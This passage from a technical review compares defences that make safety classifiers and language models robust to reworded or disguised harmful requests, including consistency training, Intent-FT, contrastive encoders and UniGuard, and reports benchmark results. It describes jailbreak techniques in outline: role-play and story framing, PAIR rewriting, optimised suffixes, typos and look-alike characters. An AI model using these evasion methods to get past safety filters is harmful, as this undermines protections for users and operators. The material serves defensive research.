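The next table shows the effect of training with the skew-aware target, in percent. The first column of results averages the flip rates of the three groups. The second counts only texts that the guard scored below 0.5, its threshold for "unsafe". Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a collection of responses with human safety labels.

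| Guard | Average flip rate | Flip rate of unsafe verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 65.4 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
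| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

The average flip rate makes the method look better than it is. The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by the same number. This can't move a score across 0.5, so it changes no verdict, yet it lowered ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate from 35.0% to 1.0% by moving texts between the groups. Temperature scaling can't change the flip rate of unsafe verdicts. Training lowered that rate for all six guards, but half of Llama Guard 3 8B's unsafe verdicts still flipped for at least one paraphrase. The flip rate of safe verdicts rose for five of the six guards but stayed below 4%.

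The small gains in accuracy, achieved without labels, are reassuring because a guard that simply ignored content would have become less accurate. But ShieldGemma still got fewer than half of the verdicts right, and making such a guard more consistent does little for safety.

#### Unseen styles

To find out whether the guards had only learned to recognise one model's way of paraphrasing, the researchers rewrote responses as Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk. They concluded that the gains generalise. The results by group, in percent, support this only in part:

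| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3 → 37.0 | 84.2 → 74.6 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9 → 27.3 | 91.3 → 82.3 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0 → 16.7 | 68.9 → 72.0 | 18.9 → 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3 → 16.7 | 88.1 → 78.4 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3 → 18.2 | 84.4 → 56.0 | 9.7 → 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6 → 25.0 | 90.7 → 56.3 | 11.5 → 10.2 |

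Flips among confidently unsafe texts fell for every guard, which matters most for recall. But flips among confidently safe texts rose for three of the six. Each of these flips blocks a text that the guard would otherwise pass. If the text is harmless, that is a false alarm, and harmless texts make up most of the traffic. For Granite Guardian 8B, the average over the three groups rose from about 36% to 39%. The same movement between groups that affects the earlier averages also affects these rates, so neither the falls nor the rises are precise.

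Pirate talk is also an odd stand-in for the rewordings a filter receives. The researchers call for tests on human-written variants, and say their method addresses natural variation in language, not deliberate attacks.

### Answering a disguised request like the plain one

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the language model's replies. A model may refuse a plain harmful request but comply when someone wraps it in a story or a role. Its refusal of the plain request then shows how it should have answered the wrapped one.

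Training uses two copies of the same model. The teacher stays frozen and sees the plain request x, while the student sees the disguised version x̃. The student writes a reply y, and both copies compute how likely they find each token of it. The training signal for token t is

δₜ = log π_student(yₜ | earlier tokens, x̃) − log π_teacher(yₜ | earlier tokens, x)

where π is the probability that a copy assigns. Suppose a model must not give recipes. When someone asks it plainly how to bake bread, it starts with "Sorry" 90% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time. When someone asks for a scene in which a baker explains every step, it starts with "Sure" 60% of the time and with "Sorry" 30%. For "Sure", δ is log(0.60/0.01) = 4.1, so training makes that word less likely. For "Sorry", δ is log(0.30/0.90) = −1.1, so training makes it more likely. Averaged over the student's replies, this difference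 is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two copies give the same probabilities.

"On-policy" means that the student trains on replies it has just written. In an earlier method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the teacher answers the plain requests once, before training, and the student learns to reproduce those answers. Han and colleagues argue that this makes the student memorise surface features of the examples. Activation consistency training, also an earlier method, trains the student's internal vectors to match the teacher's, which makes it closer to intent-invariant embeddings. It needs the two prompts to share tokens, and a full paraphrase may not share any with the original. According to Han and colleagues, it gives no consistent improvement over BCT.

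#### Held-out attacks and lost abilities

For jailbreaks, the researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with one disguised version, and tested them on 100 other requests. BCT and the new method did about equally well against a fixed set of disguised requests. Attacks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time on the undefended models and at most 4% of the time after either kind of training.

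A harder test used an attacker trained with reinforcement learning against each defended model. The table gives its success rate on 83 held-out requests, counting a request as a success if any of up to 40 attempts worked. The other columns show accuracy on school and competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and following precise instructions (IFEval). All figures are percentages.

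| Model and training | Attack success | MATH-500 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95 | 89.2 | 40.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 16.9 | 87.6 | 39.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0.0 | 88.6 | 43.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100 | 80.8 | 57.1 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 12.0 | 57.4 | 16.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 1.2 | 59.2 | 37.9 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94 | 90.6 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
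| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0.0 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 0.0 | 88.4 | 57.6 | 62.1 |

The drop in attack success is large, and it holds for requests that were absent from training. With 83 requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.4%. The attacker also started from examples of the same role-play style as the training data, so the test says little about misspellings, look-alike characters or other kinds of disguise. (The paper's abstract, introduction and main text give conflicting averages for BCT. The detailed results in the table put it at about 10%.)

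Qwen3-8B lost 22 points on mathematics and 19 on science, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. The on-policy method usually reduced capabilities less than BCT did. The difference was enormous for gpt-oss-20b, which got almost nothing right after BCT. That model's perfect resistance to attack is therefore trivial, because a model that no longer answers anything useful can't give an attacker useful answers either.

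Han and colleagues also trained models to ignore a user's mistaken opinion about a multiple-choice question. They measured invariance directly, as the share of questions that got the same answer with and without the opinion. This share rose from 84.3% to 89.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 78.4% to 86.7% for Nemotron-30B, and from 86.2% to 90.3% for gpt-oss-20b. Even after training on 14,222 pairs, the models gave different answers with and without the opinion on about one question in ten.

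The method can only teach the model what the teacher already does. If the model answers a harmful request in its plain form, the pair trains the student to answer the disguised version too. Training is also slower because the student writes new replies at every step. The jailbreak runs took about 16 hours in total, versus about 20 minutes for BCT.

### Writing out the intent before answering

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) introduces Intent-FT, which trains a model to state what a request asks for before responding. The training data includes 100 disguised harmful requests for which the plain version is known. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, is given both versions and writes a short passage that works out the plain request from the disguised one, followed by a safe reply. The target model is given only the disguised request and learns to produce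 the passage and the reply. The data also includes 500 harmless requests, prepared the same way but with ordinary answers. The passages don't include a judgment of whether the request is harmful, because a wrong judgment could cause a needless refusal.

The training loss doesn't compare different wordings of a request, so consistency has to come from the model's written description of the intent. If the model describes a disguised request and its plain version in the same words, it will probably answer them the same way. But the original request stays in the model's input while it writes the reply, so the disguise can still influence the answer.

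The table shows the percentage of 100 test requests for which PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites the whole request, got a fully harmful answer.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 99 | 98 |
| Prompt that asks for the intent first | 32 | 89 | 60 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| Intent-FT | 19 | 22 | 40 |

Against an attack that optimises text added to the request, Intent-FT lowered the success rate from 90% to 7% for Llama and from 63% to 0% for GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 99% to 49% for Qwen. An answer counted as a success only if the judge, GPT-4.1, gave it the maximum harmfulness score of 10. Under PAIR, GPT-4.1 mini's answers still averaged 6.5 out of 10 after Intent-FT, so the 40% success rate leaves out many partly harmful answers.

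It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from writing the intent, because the training examples also differed. Ordinary safety fine-tuning used plain harmful requests, while Intent-FT used disguised ones. In a separate experiment that better isolates the effect of the written intent, Yeo and colleagues gave untrained models intents written by the trained ones, along with attack prompts that had previously worked. This stopped most of the attacks on Llama and nearly all of those on GPT-4.1 mini but helped Qwen much less, so recognising the intent is evidently useful only if the model then refuses the request.

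Intent-FT had a modest effect on ability. Llama lost 4.8 points on a set of science questions and about 2 points on each of two other benchmarks, while Qwen stayed level or improved. On 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as how to "smash" an exam, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused less often after the training. Yeo and colleagues also tried two moderation classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. PAIR still succeeded more than half the time against each, and OpenAI's classifier considerably increased refusals of the harmless prompts. Neither classifier was trained for invariance, so the comparison doesn't show how a contrastively trained filter would perform.

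### What each method needs and leaves behind

| | Contrastive training | Consistent scores | On-policy consistency | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pairs of wordings, plus labels for the classifier | Paraphrase sets and an existing guard | Disguised requests with plain versions that the model already handles well | Disguised and harmless requests with written intents |
| Extra time per request | One pass through an encoder | None beyond the guard | None | The time to write the intent |
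| Reusable vector | Yes | No | No | No, but the written intent is reusable |
| Trivial solution | The same vector for every text | The same score for every text | A refusal of every request | A refusal after every stated intent |

The methods that need no labels rely on a model's judgement. A guard trained on its own scores keeps its systematic errors, and a student model can be no safer than its teacher. Contrastive training relies instead on the classifier's labels, which an operator can check and change.

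A small encoder has a latency advantage because it can block a request before the language model starts generating a reply. Intent-FT adds text to every reply, including the great majority that are harmless. On-policy training adds no latency once it is complete. Both training methods require permission to fine-tune the protected model, whereas a separate filter works in front of any model.

Only contrastive training produces a vector meant for comparison with other texts. An operator can use it to find earlier variants of a request, group new attacks, or relabel stored cases when the policy changes. A single safety score can't support these uses because unrelated requests, such as a question about bread and one about eggs, may both score 0.95. The intents that Intent-FT generates could serve a similar purpose if an encoder embedded them, much as CaseLaw embeds summaries of posts. Generating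 them would make this slower.

These methods need different safeguards against trivial solutions. InfoNCE uses negatives to prevent collapse, but the consistency loss on scores has no such term, so a guard that passes everything has a loss of zero. The mean target caused a drift in that direction. In Han and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, every training pair was harmful, so a student that refused everything would have matched a teacher that refused each plain request. Intent-FT counters this by including five harmless examples for each harmful one.

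In the joint training described earlier, developers could add a penalty on |p − p′|, the difference between the classifier's probabilities for a request and its rewording. A constant score would make this penalty zero, but training on labels would discourage it, because cross-entropy on balanced labels can't fall below 0.69 unless the classifier distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. The contrastive term would bring distant wordings closer together, and the added penalty would act on pairs that are close in the embedding space but fall on opposite sides of the classifier's boundary.

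## Evidence on new phrasings, new obfuscations and new datasets

Detectors usually do well on texts that resemble their training data, so a test's value depends on how its texts differ from that data. The table lists six kinds of difference, ordered roughly by difficulty. Its examples use the imaginary filter that must flag cooking instructions, trained on "How do I bake bread?" and one language model's paraphrases of that question.

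| What is new | Example | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | Another paraphrase from the same model | The encoder didn't just memorise its training texts | It may have learned the habits of that model |
| The generator or style | A paraphrase from another model or a person | The invariance isn't tied to one generator | Other kinds of alteration, such as misspelling |
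| The type of obfuscation | "How do I bake br3ad?" | The invariance extends to an untrained kind of alteration | Requests with other intents |
| The intent | "How do I bake scones?" and its rewordings | What the encoder learned carries over to other requests | Other sources and labelling rules |
| The dataset | Questions from a cooking forum, labelled by other people | The detector copes with several changes at once | Which change causes the remaining errors |
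| An author who adapts | A text revised after each verdict | The detector holds against that author's number of tries | Other authors and more tries |

The order is only rough, because a new dataset can be nearly identical to the old one and a new style can be very different from the old ones. "New" here means new to the fine-tuning. The pretrained network has already processed a huge amount of text, including typos and odd capitals, so a good result on an alteration missing from the fine-tuning data may come entirely from pretraining and not from the contrastive loss.

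### New wordings, translators and generators

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how a contrastively trained filter handles rewording. The filter checks prompts for image generators against a list of forbidden concepts. A small trainable layer on top of a frozen text encoder embeds each concept and the prompt, giving more weight to prompt words related to the concept. The filter blocks the prompt if the prompt's embedding is close enough to the embedding of any concept on the list.

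Training uses a supervised contrastive loss with the concept as the anchor. The positive is a prompt that contains the concept. The negatives are the other prompts in the batch and a safe look-alike, which a language model writes by removing the concept from the positive and leaving the rest unchanged. For the concept "bread", the positive might be "A child holds a slice of bread" and the look-alike "A child holds a kite".

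For the test, a language model replaced the concept word in each prompt with a synonym. The filter's ROC-AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.914, while that of BERTScore, a similarity measure based on pretrained vectors, fell from 0.783 to 0.591. The filter classified 82.8% of the prompts in the synonym test correctly, compared with 76.4% for a language model with 7 billion parameters and 54.9% for a plain word list. This is good evidence that the filter is robust to synonyms, but the test was relatively easy because the rest of each sentence stayed the same.

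Removing the safe look-alikes from training lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.922 on the original prompts and 0.607 on the synonyms. Both tests use the same safe prompts as their harmless half, so the lower score on synonyms suggests that the layer had come to rely on the exact word. Besides reducing false alarms, harmless look-alikes used as negatives therefore also seem to help the encoder recognise rewordings.

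*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tests similarity search across languages. The detector uses a multilingual encoder to compare each new prompt with a stored codebook of embeddings of known English jailbreak prompts. On curated benchmarks made up mostly of standard jailbreak templates, its ROC-AUC reached 0.993, and it caught 78% to 92% of the unsafe prompts with a false positive rate of at most 1%. It was unreliable on more varied or deliberately rephrased content. So the search carries over reliably to a new language only when the prompt is otherwise similar to known jailbreaks.

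Results also depended on the translation. With a quarter of the codebook, recall on one benchmark was 64.5% for one Russian version of the prompts and 77.1% for another. The false positive rate was also higher for the second version, at 32.8% compared with 23.2%, so that version seems to have been closer to the codebook as a whole. An embedding that ignored wording would have given both versions about the same scores. Doubling the codebook raised recall on the first version to 72.0%, but it also raised the false positive rate to 30.5%, so storing more known attacks doesn't replace a better encoder.

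Few studies of contrastive training exclude a whole generator or style from training to test on it. TwinGate performed almost as well when its training data excluded one language model's fragments, though the data still included fragments from a model of the same family. The guards that Pinneri and Louizos trained for consistent scores had mixed results on unseen styles such as pirate talk.

### New types of obfuscation

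Invariance to one kind of alteration doesn't reliably extend to another. SCAT's synonym pairs helped against one word-replacement attack but hurt against another, and HateProof's contrastive loss lowered average scores on modified memes.

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a study from Meta, tested eight simple obfuscations on a system trained only on clean text. For each request, the system retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones from a library, then passes them to a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which classifies the request. The researchers compared this system with the same language model fine-tuned without retrieval.

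The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 on this test set because about half the prompts are unsafe. The concepts come from the Latent Guard dataset, which reserves some of them for testing.

| Alteration | Llama 3, trained concepts | Class-RAG, trained concepts | Llama 3, unseen concepts | Class-RAG, unseen concepts |
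|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Changed case | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Typos | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.825 | 0.839 |
| Similar characters | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.709 | 0.780 |
| Split words | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.874 |
| Average of all conditions | 0.908 | 0.938 | 0.915 | 0.920 |

Perfect scores on clean text did not predict performance on typos or substitutions of similar characters. Changes of case did not affect the language model even without training on them, probably because of its pretraining. Retrieval helped most with similar characters, but its average advantage fell from 0.030 on trained concepts to 0.005 on unseen ones. The researchers did not train the system for invariance to wording, so these results are mainly a baseline for contrastive training to beat.

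*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of detecting AI-written text, comes close to testing detectors on obfuscations withheld from training. Its training corpus includes texts with altered characters. Cleaning up the characters turned many of these texts into exact copies of the originals, and removing the duplicates deleted three types of alteration from the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector trained on the cleaned corpus caught 79.5% of AI-written texts in uncleaned test data, while one trained on the uncleaned corpus caught 93.8%. Cleaning the test texts raised the second detector's figure to 96.6%.

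The 14-point difference between the first two detectors comes largely from ordinary labelled examples of the missing alterations, without any contrastive loss. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because cleaning also changes punctuation and spacing in the rest of the corpus. The last figure shows that developers may not need to train the encoder to handle some obfuscations. A fixed program can change look-alike characters back to the originals before the text reaches the encoder, although it can't undo a paraphrase.

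Mady and colleagues also added paraphrases and a supervised contrastive loss, but this did not improve their best detector. The loss therefore can't be assumed to help in every case, though the result may have little relevance to moderation. Their detector has to identify who wrote a text, so wording is part of the evidence and invariance to it may be harmful. They also kept only paraphrases with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the original, which may have removed the most informative pairs.

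A single average score can mix new kinds of alteration with ones used in training. The training data for the guard model in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) includes 38,729 examples obfuscated in eight ways. The evaluation covers five of these and three others: all lower case, all capitals and informal rewriting. But the training data already includes random capitalisation, so only informal rewriting is clearly new.

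### New intents

Liu and colleagues withheld 145 of their 723 concepts from training. On prompts with these concepts, the filter's ROC-AUC was 0.944 in the original wording and 0.913 with synonyms. The synonym score is almost the same as for trained concepts, so the filter's ability to match a concept with its synonyms carried over well to concepts it wasn't trained on.

However, the researchers added the new concepts to the filter's list before the test, so the result doesn't show that the filter can recognise a new kind of harm by itself. Using a list suits an intent-invariant embedding, which only has to record what a text asks for, while the operator's list or labels determine what to block. But the filter then depends on the list. On prompts from another dataset, Unsafe Diffusion, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 60.0% when the list contained only half of the training concepts.

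### JDPI on new datasets

Yan Qiu and Yuanyuan Li tested transfer between datasets more thoroughly in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, which introduces a detector called JDPI. Its training pairs group texts only by their harmful/benign label, and the CoSENT loss compares the similarities of the positive and negative pairs:

L = log( 1 + Σₚ Σₙ exp[λ(sₙ − sₚ)] )

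where sₚ is the cosine similarity of a positive pair, sₙ that of a negative pair, and λ a scale. The sums run over all the pairs in the batch. The loss is low if every positive pair is clearly more similar than every negative pair, even if the pairs have no text in common.

Suppose λ = 20 and the batch contains one positive pair and one negative pair. If the positive pair has a similarity of 0.6 and the negative pair 0.5, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.13. If the negative pair has a similarity of 0.7, the loss rises to log(1 + e²), or about 2.13. CoSENT rewards only the right order and a sufficient gap, unlike a loss that aims for a similarity of 1.

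After training, JDPI divides the harmful and the benign examples into 4 to 12 clusters each and uses the average of each cluster as a prototype. If d_h and d_b are the cosine distances from a new text to the nearest harmful and the nearest benign prototype, its score is

p = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

The researchers use validation data to choose the temperature T and the threshold for p. They compare JDPI with a linear classifier that uses the same encoder but needs additional labelled examples.

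#### Results within and between datasets

Of the four datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain prompts, BeaverTails contains questions with answers, and TomGibbs contains jailbreak attempts spread over several turns. Contrastive fine-tuning raised JDPI's accuracy by 14.8 points on WildGuardMix, 16.5 on WildJailbreak, 9.1 on BeaverTails and 18.0 on TomGibbs. It raised the linear classifier's accuracy by 3.8 to 12.6 points.

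These gains are measured against the original encoder, which had never seen the labels. They show that adapting the encoder to labelled data helps, but not that a contrastive loss works better than cross-entropy. JDPI's larger gains make sense, since its prototype rule can't reweight the entries of a poor embedding as a linear classifier can.

The table gives the results in percent, except for ROC-AUC. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the detector misses. For the transfers, the researchers trained on one dataset, tested on another without further adaptation, and averaged the results over all 12 combinations.

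| | Linear classifier | JDPI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on WildGuardMix | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Accuracy on WildJailbreak | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| Accuracy on BeaverTails | 82.2 | 80.5 |
| Accuracy over 12 transfers | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| False positive rate over 12 transfers | 47.3 | 32.6 |
| False negative rate over 12 transfers | 16.7 | 26.1 |
| ROC-AUC over 12 transfers | 0.764 | 0.769 |

Qiu and Li conclude that JDPI is more robust to a change of dataset because its mean accuracy is higher. The other rows make this doubtful. JDPI raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful texts, which a stricter threshold would also cause. The ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is almost the same for both detectors.

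Almost 90% of JDPI's advantage comes from the three transfers from TomGibbs, by far the smallest dataset. Over the other nine transfers, its mean advantage is only about 0.2 points. In the transfers from TomGibbs, the linear classifier flagged 72% to 91% of the benign texts, so a better threshold might have removed much of the gap.

Neither detector would be usable on a new dataset. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, JDPI at its transfer rates would correctly flag 74 of them and raise about 32,600 false alarms, a precision of 0.2%. Several of the accuracies are also close to those of a trivial rule. When trained on WildJailbreak, JDPI was 61.1% accurate on BeaverTails, where flagging every request would be 55.4% accurate.

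#### What the transfers leave unclear

The best transfers are between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, with accuracies of 92.0% and 90.9%. But some prompts used to develop the detector on one dataset also appear in the other's test set. Without these two transfers, JDPI's mean accuracy falls to 68.0% and the classifier's to 66.1%.

BeaverTails labels depend on the answer as well as the question, so testing a detector trained to judge prompts on this dataset changes the task as well as the wording. The drop from about 95% to about 70% therefore doesn't measure only sensitivity to wording.

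The study used a single random seed, and JDPI's mean advantage is small enough that another seed could change it. JDPI also beat Llama Guard 3 8B by 9.4 to 24.0 points of accuracy, but Llama Guard was not adapted to the data, unlike JDPI, which was adapted to each of the four datasets. Most importantly, the training contained no paraphrase pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate invariance to wording.

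TomGibbs includes conversations with harmful-sounding vocabulary and benign goals. When JDPI's input was the whole conversation up to each turn, it flagged 45% of these at some point and none of the entirely benign conversations. This fits the earlier evidence that detectors rely on individual words.

#### Sharper clusters, worse detection

In an optional second stage, Qiu and Li divided the harmful training texts into clusters and trained the encoder to separate the clusters from one another and from benign texts. They repeated this five times and measured separation with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when texts are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

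On WildGuardMix, the silhouette score rose from 0.22 to 0.89 for the harmful clusters but fell from 0.91 to 0.47 for the harmful/benign division. JDPI's ROC-AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTails. The linear classifier lost less than 0.01 on each dataset, so the embeddings still contained much of the information, but the distances to the prototypes had become less useful.

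This is a reason not to judge an encoder by how neat its clusters look. It isn't strong evidence against grouping texts by intent, because an algorithm formed these clusters from the encoder's vectors. If the encoder had grouped texts by vocabulary or template, the second stage would have reinforced that grouping. The refined encoder improved some measures on TomGibbs and lowered others.

### Other detectors on new datasets

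Liu and colleagues' filter reached 79.4% accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion and 70.1% on I2P++, which combines unsafe prompts with ordinary image captions. They also trained a harmful/harmless classifier with the same architecture on the same prompts, and it reached 73.7% and 65.4%. This supports training the encoder to match prompts to concepts instead of classifying them as harmful or harmless. However, they chose the filter's threshold separately for each dataset, which an operator with unlabelled traffic couldn't do.

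I2P++ was much harder for Class-RAG than any of the eight obfuscations applied to the original dataset. The area under the precision–recall curve averaged only 0.235 across clean and obfuscated versions of the I2P++ prompts. Chen, Shen and colleagues then added 1,691 examples to the library, drawn from separate portions of I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, which raised the average to 0.677 without retraining. (One table in the paper lists 0.912, but its rows average about 0.68.) A stored library is therefore easy to adapt to a new source once some labelled examples from it exist.

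#### Implicit hate speech

Research on implicit hate speech offers a better comparison of positive pairs across datasets. Implicit hate speech insinuates hostility, and some datasets pair each hateful post with a plain statement of what it implies. A harmless equivalent would be the post "This loaf could hold a door open" paired with the statement "This bread is too hard".

Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, compared six training methods, all of which include cross-entropy, on the same encoders with the same preprocessing and four random seeds. They trained each encoder on either IHC (tweets) or SBIC (Reddit posts), then tested it on both and on DynaHate, a set of deliberately challenging examples. The table shows BERT's macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The last column averages the four scores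 on datasets the encoder was not trained on.

| Method | Partner of a hateful post | IHC to IHC | SBIC to SBIC | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | None | 77.7 | 83.7 | 57.6 |
| Supervised contrastive | Any post with the same label | 77.7 | 83.7 | 58.1 |
| AugSH | The post with synonyms | 77.8 | 82.3 | 58.3 |
| ImpCon | Its implied statement | 78.0 | 83.8 | 60.3 |
| ImpSH | Its implied statement | 78.3 | 84.1 | 61.1 |
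| SharedCon | Posts with the same label and similar meaning | 78.4 | 83.8 | 62.2 |

The methods score nearly the same on familiar datasets but differ more on new ones. On new datasets, grouping posts only by label and pairing them with versions reworded using synonyms each added less than a point, while the methods that pair posts by meaning added about 3 to 5 points. AugSH and ImpSH use the same triplet loss and differ only in what they pair each hateful post with, so the 2.9-point difference between them is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters.

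But even the best transfer average is over 15 points below the lowest score on a familiar dataset. The gains also depend on the starting model. When HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, was trained on SBIC, pairing examples by implied statements or similar meaning changed the transfer scores by about a point or less. The study supports training on pairs that share a meaning and differ widely in wording, but it doesn't show that such training solves the problem of new datasets.

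### UniGuard and new interfaces

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) use a contrastive loss in *UNIGUARD* to make a guard model consistent across interfaces, the formats in which it receives a text. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each as a conversation and as records of one or several AI agents at work. They kept the original prompts and, where available, the original answers.

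The contrastive part uses the supervised contrastive loss described earlier, with a temperature of 0.07. Two versions form a positive pair only if they come from the same case and have the same safe/unsafe label. A safe and an unsafe version of the same case form a negative pair, so the guard can't minimise the loss just by recognising the case. A separate calibration loss penalises the guard when its confidence on one version differs too much from the average probability it gives the right label across the other versions.

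Pham and colleagues tested the guard on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. ATBench contains agent records in a new layout, and the other two give the guard a policy to apply. The table shows F1 scores for the same small model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, after different kinds of training on the rewritten cases.

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
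| None | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Labels | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Labels and calibration | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| Labels and contrastive loss | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| All three | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

Most of the improvement over the original guard comes from ordinary training on the new versions. The researchers credit the contrastive loss with 20.5 points, the difference between the full method and training with labels and calibration. But calibration without the contrastive loss made results worse, which inflates this difference. Adding the contrastive loss to training on labels alone still gives a large gain of 13.5 points from the same data.

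The gain doesn't depend on this particular loss. Replacing it with a consistency penalty gave an average of 68.4, and replacing it with a triplet loss gave 69.1. A prototype loss that grouped texts only by their safe/unsafe label gave 49.6, compared with 65.6 for one that grouped them by case. Placing the embeddings of different versions of the same case close together therefore seems to matter more than which loss is used to do it.

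The researchers also measured invariance directly on 100 cases set aside for tuning, by checking how often a text's nearest neighbour in the embedding space came from the same case. The rate was 3% with the original guard, 18% with the contrastive loss removed, and 43% with the full method. This is a large improvement on new cases, but they came from the same generator as the training cases, and more than half of the nearest neighbours still belonged to a different case.

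Leaving all single-agent records out of training lowered the ATBench score only from 66.4 to 62.4. This suggests some transfer to an interface not seen in training, although the training data still contained multi-agent records.

UniGuard provides the best evidence that adding a contrastive loss improves on ordinary training with the same variants, but it doesn't test rewording. Its variants reveal different evidence about a case, and the paper explicitly distinguishes them from paraphrases. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses, the full method lowered F1 by an average of 0.35 points, so there is no sign that it made the guard better at judging prompts.

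### The missing comparison

No published study appears to make the comparison needed to show whether contrastive training generalises to new forms of rewording. This would mean training one model contrastively on pairs of reworded requests and another ordinarily on the same variants, then testing both on a type of rewording withheld from training. UniGuard includes the ordinary-training baseline but varies the interface rather than the wording. The studies of new obfuscations lack either a contrastive version or a matched baseline.

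In a matched comparison from robotics, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) fine-tunes one copy of a robot-control model on paraphrased instructions and another on the original ones. The first copy's success rate was 27.2 points higher on phrasings withheld from training, with no clear difference on the original instructions. The largest remaining gap was on instructions with typos and unusual capitals, which the training had not included. This shows that plain augmentation helps but has limits. The study did not test contrastive training.

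For moderation, the experiment needs four versions of the same encoder and classifier:

| Version | Training texts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original requests | Cross-entropy |
| B | Originals and reworded variants | Cross-entropy |
| C | Same as B | Cross-entropy and a contrastive loss that pairs variants of one request |
| D | Same as B | Cross-entropy and a contrastive loss that pairs requests with the same label |

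The difference between A and B measures how much the variants help, and the difference between B and C measures how much the contrastive loss helps. Comparing C with D separates the effect of invariance to wording from that of grouping by verdict alone. All four versions should get the same number of training steps and the same tuning effort, and the researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds.

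The researchers would alter requests in several ways, such as paraphrases, back-translations, typos, look-alike characters and changes of framing, and leave one type out of training at a time. They would then test the missing type on intents that occur in training and, separately, on new intents. They would have to alter harmless requests in the same ways, including those that resemble harmful ones, since a classifier could otherwise treat any strange spelling as a sign of harm.

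The researchers should set the threshold on unaltered harmless requests, for example at a false positive rate of 1%, and keep it fixed. They would then report recall and false alarms on the withheld type. To detect a rise in recall from 80% to 85% with reasonable certainty, they would need about 900 harmful requests for each version, or fewer if they compare the versions request by request. They should also measure the cosine similarity between each variant and its original to check whether any improvement comes from more stable embeddings.

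If C beat B only on the trained types, contrastive training would be a better way to learn known alterations, but developers would have to keep collecting new ones. If C also beat B on the withheld types, the case for a general invariance to wording would be much stronger. Existing results don't clearly support either outcome. UniGuard's 13.5-point gain is encouraging, but the contrastive losses in DeBERTa-ConPara and HateProof brought no comparable benefit. Even a clear success on fixed test texts wouldn't establish robustness against people who adapt their wording to the detector. In one test in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026), three of the five detectors failed against paraphrases tailored to each of them.
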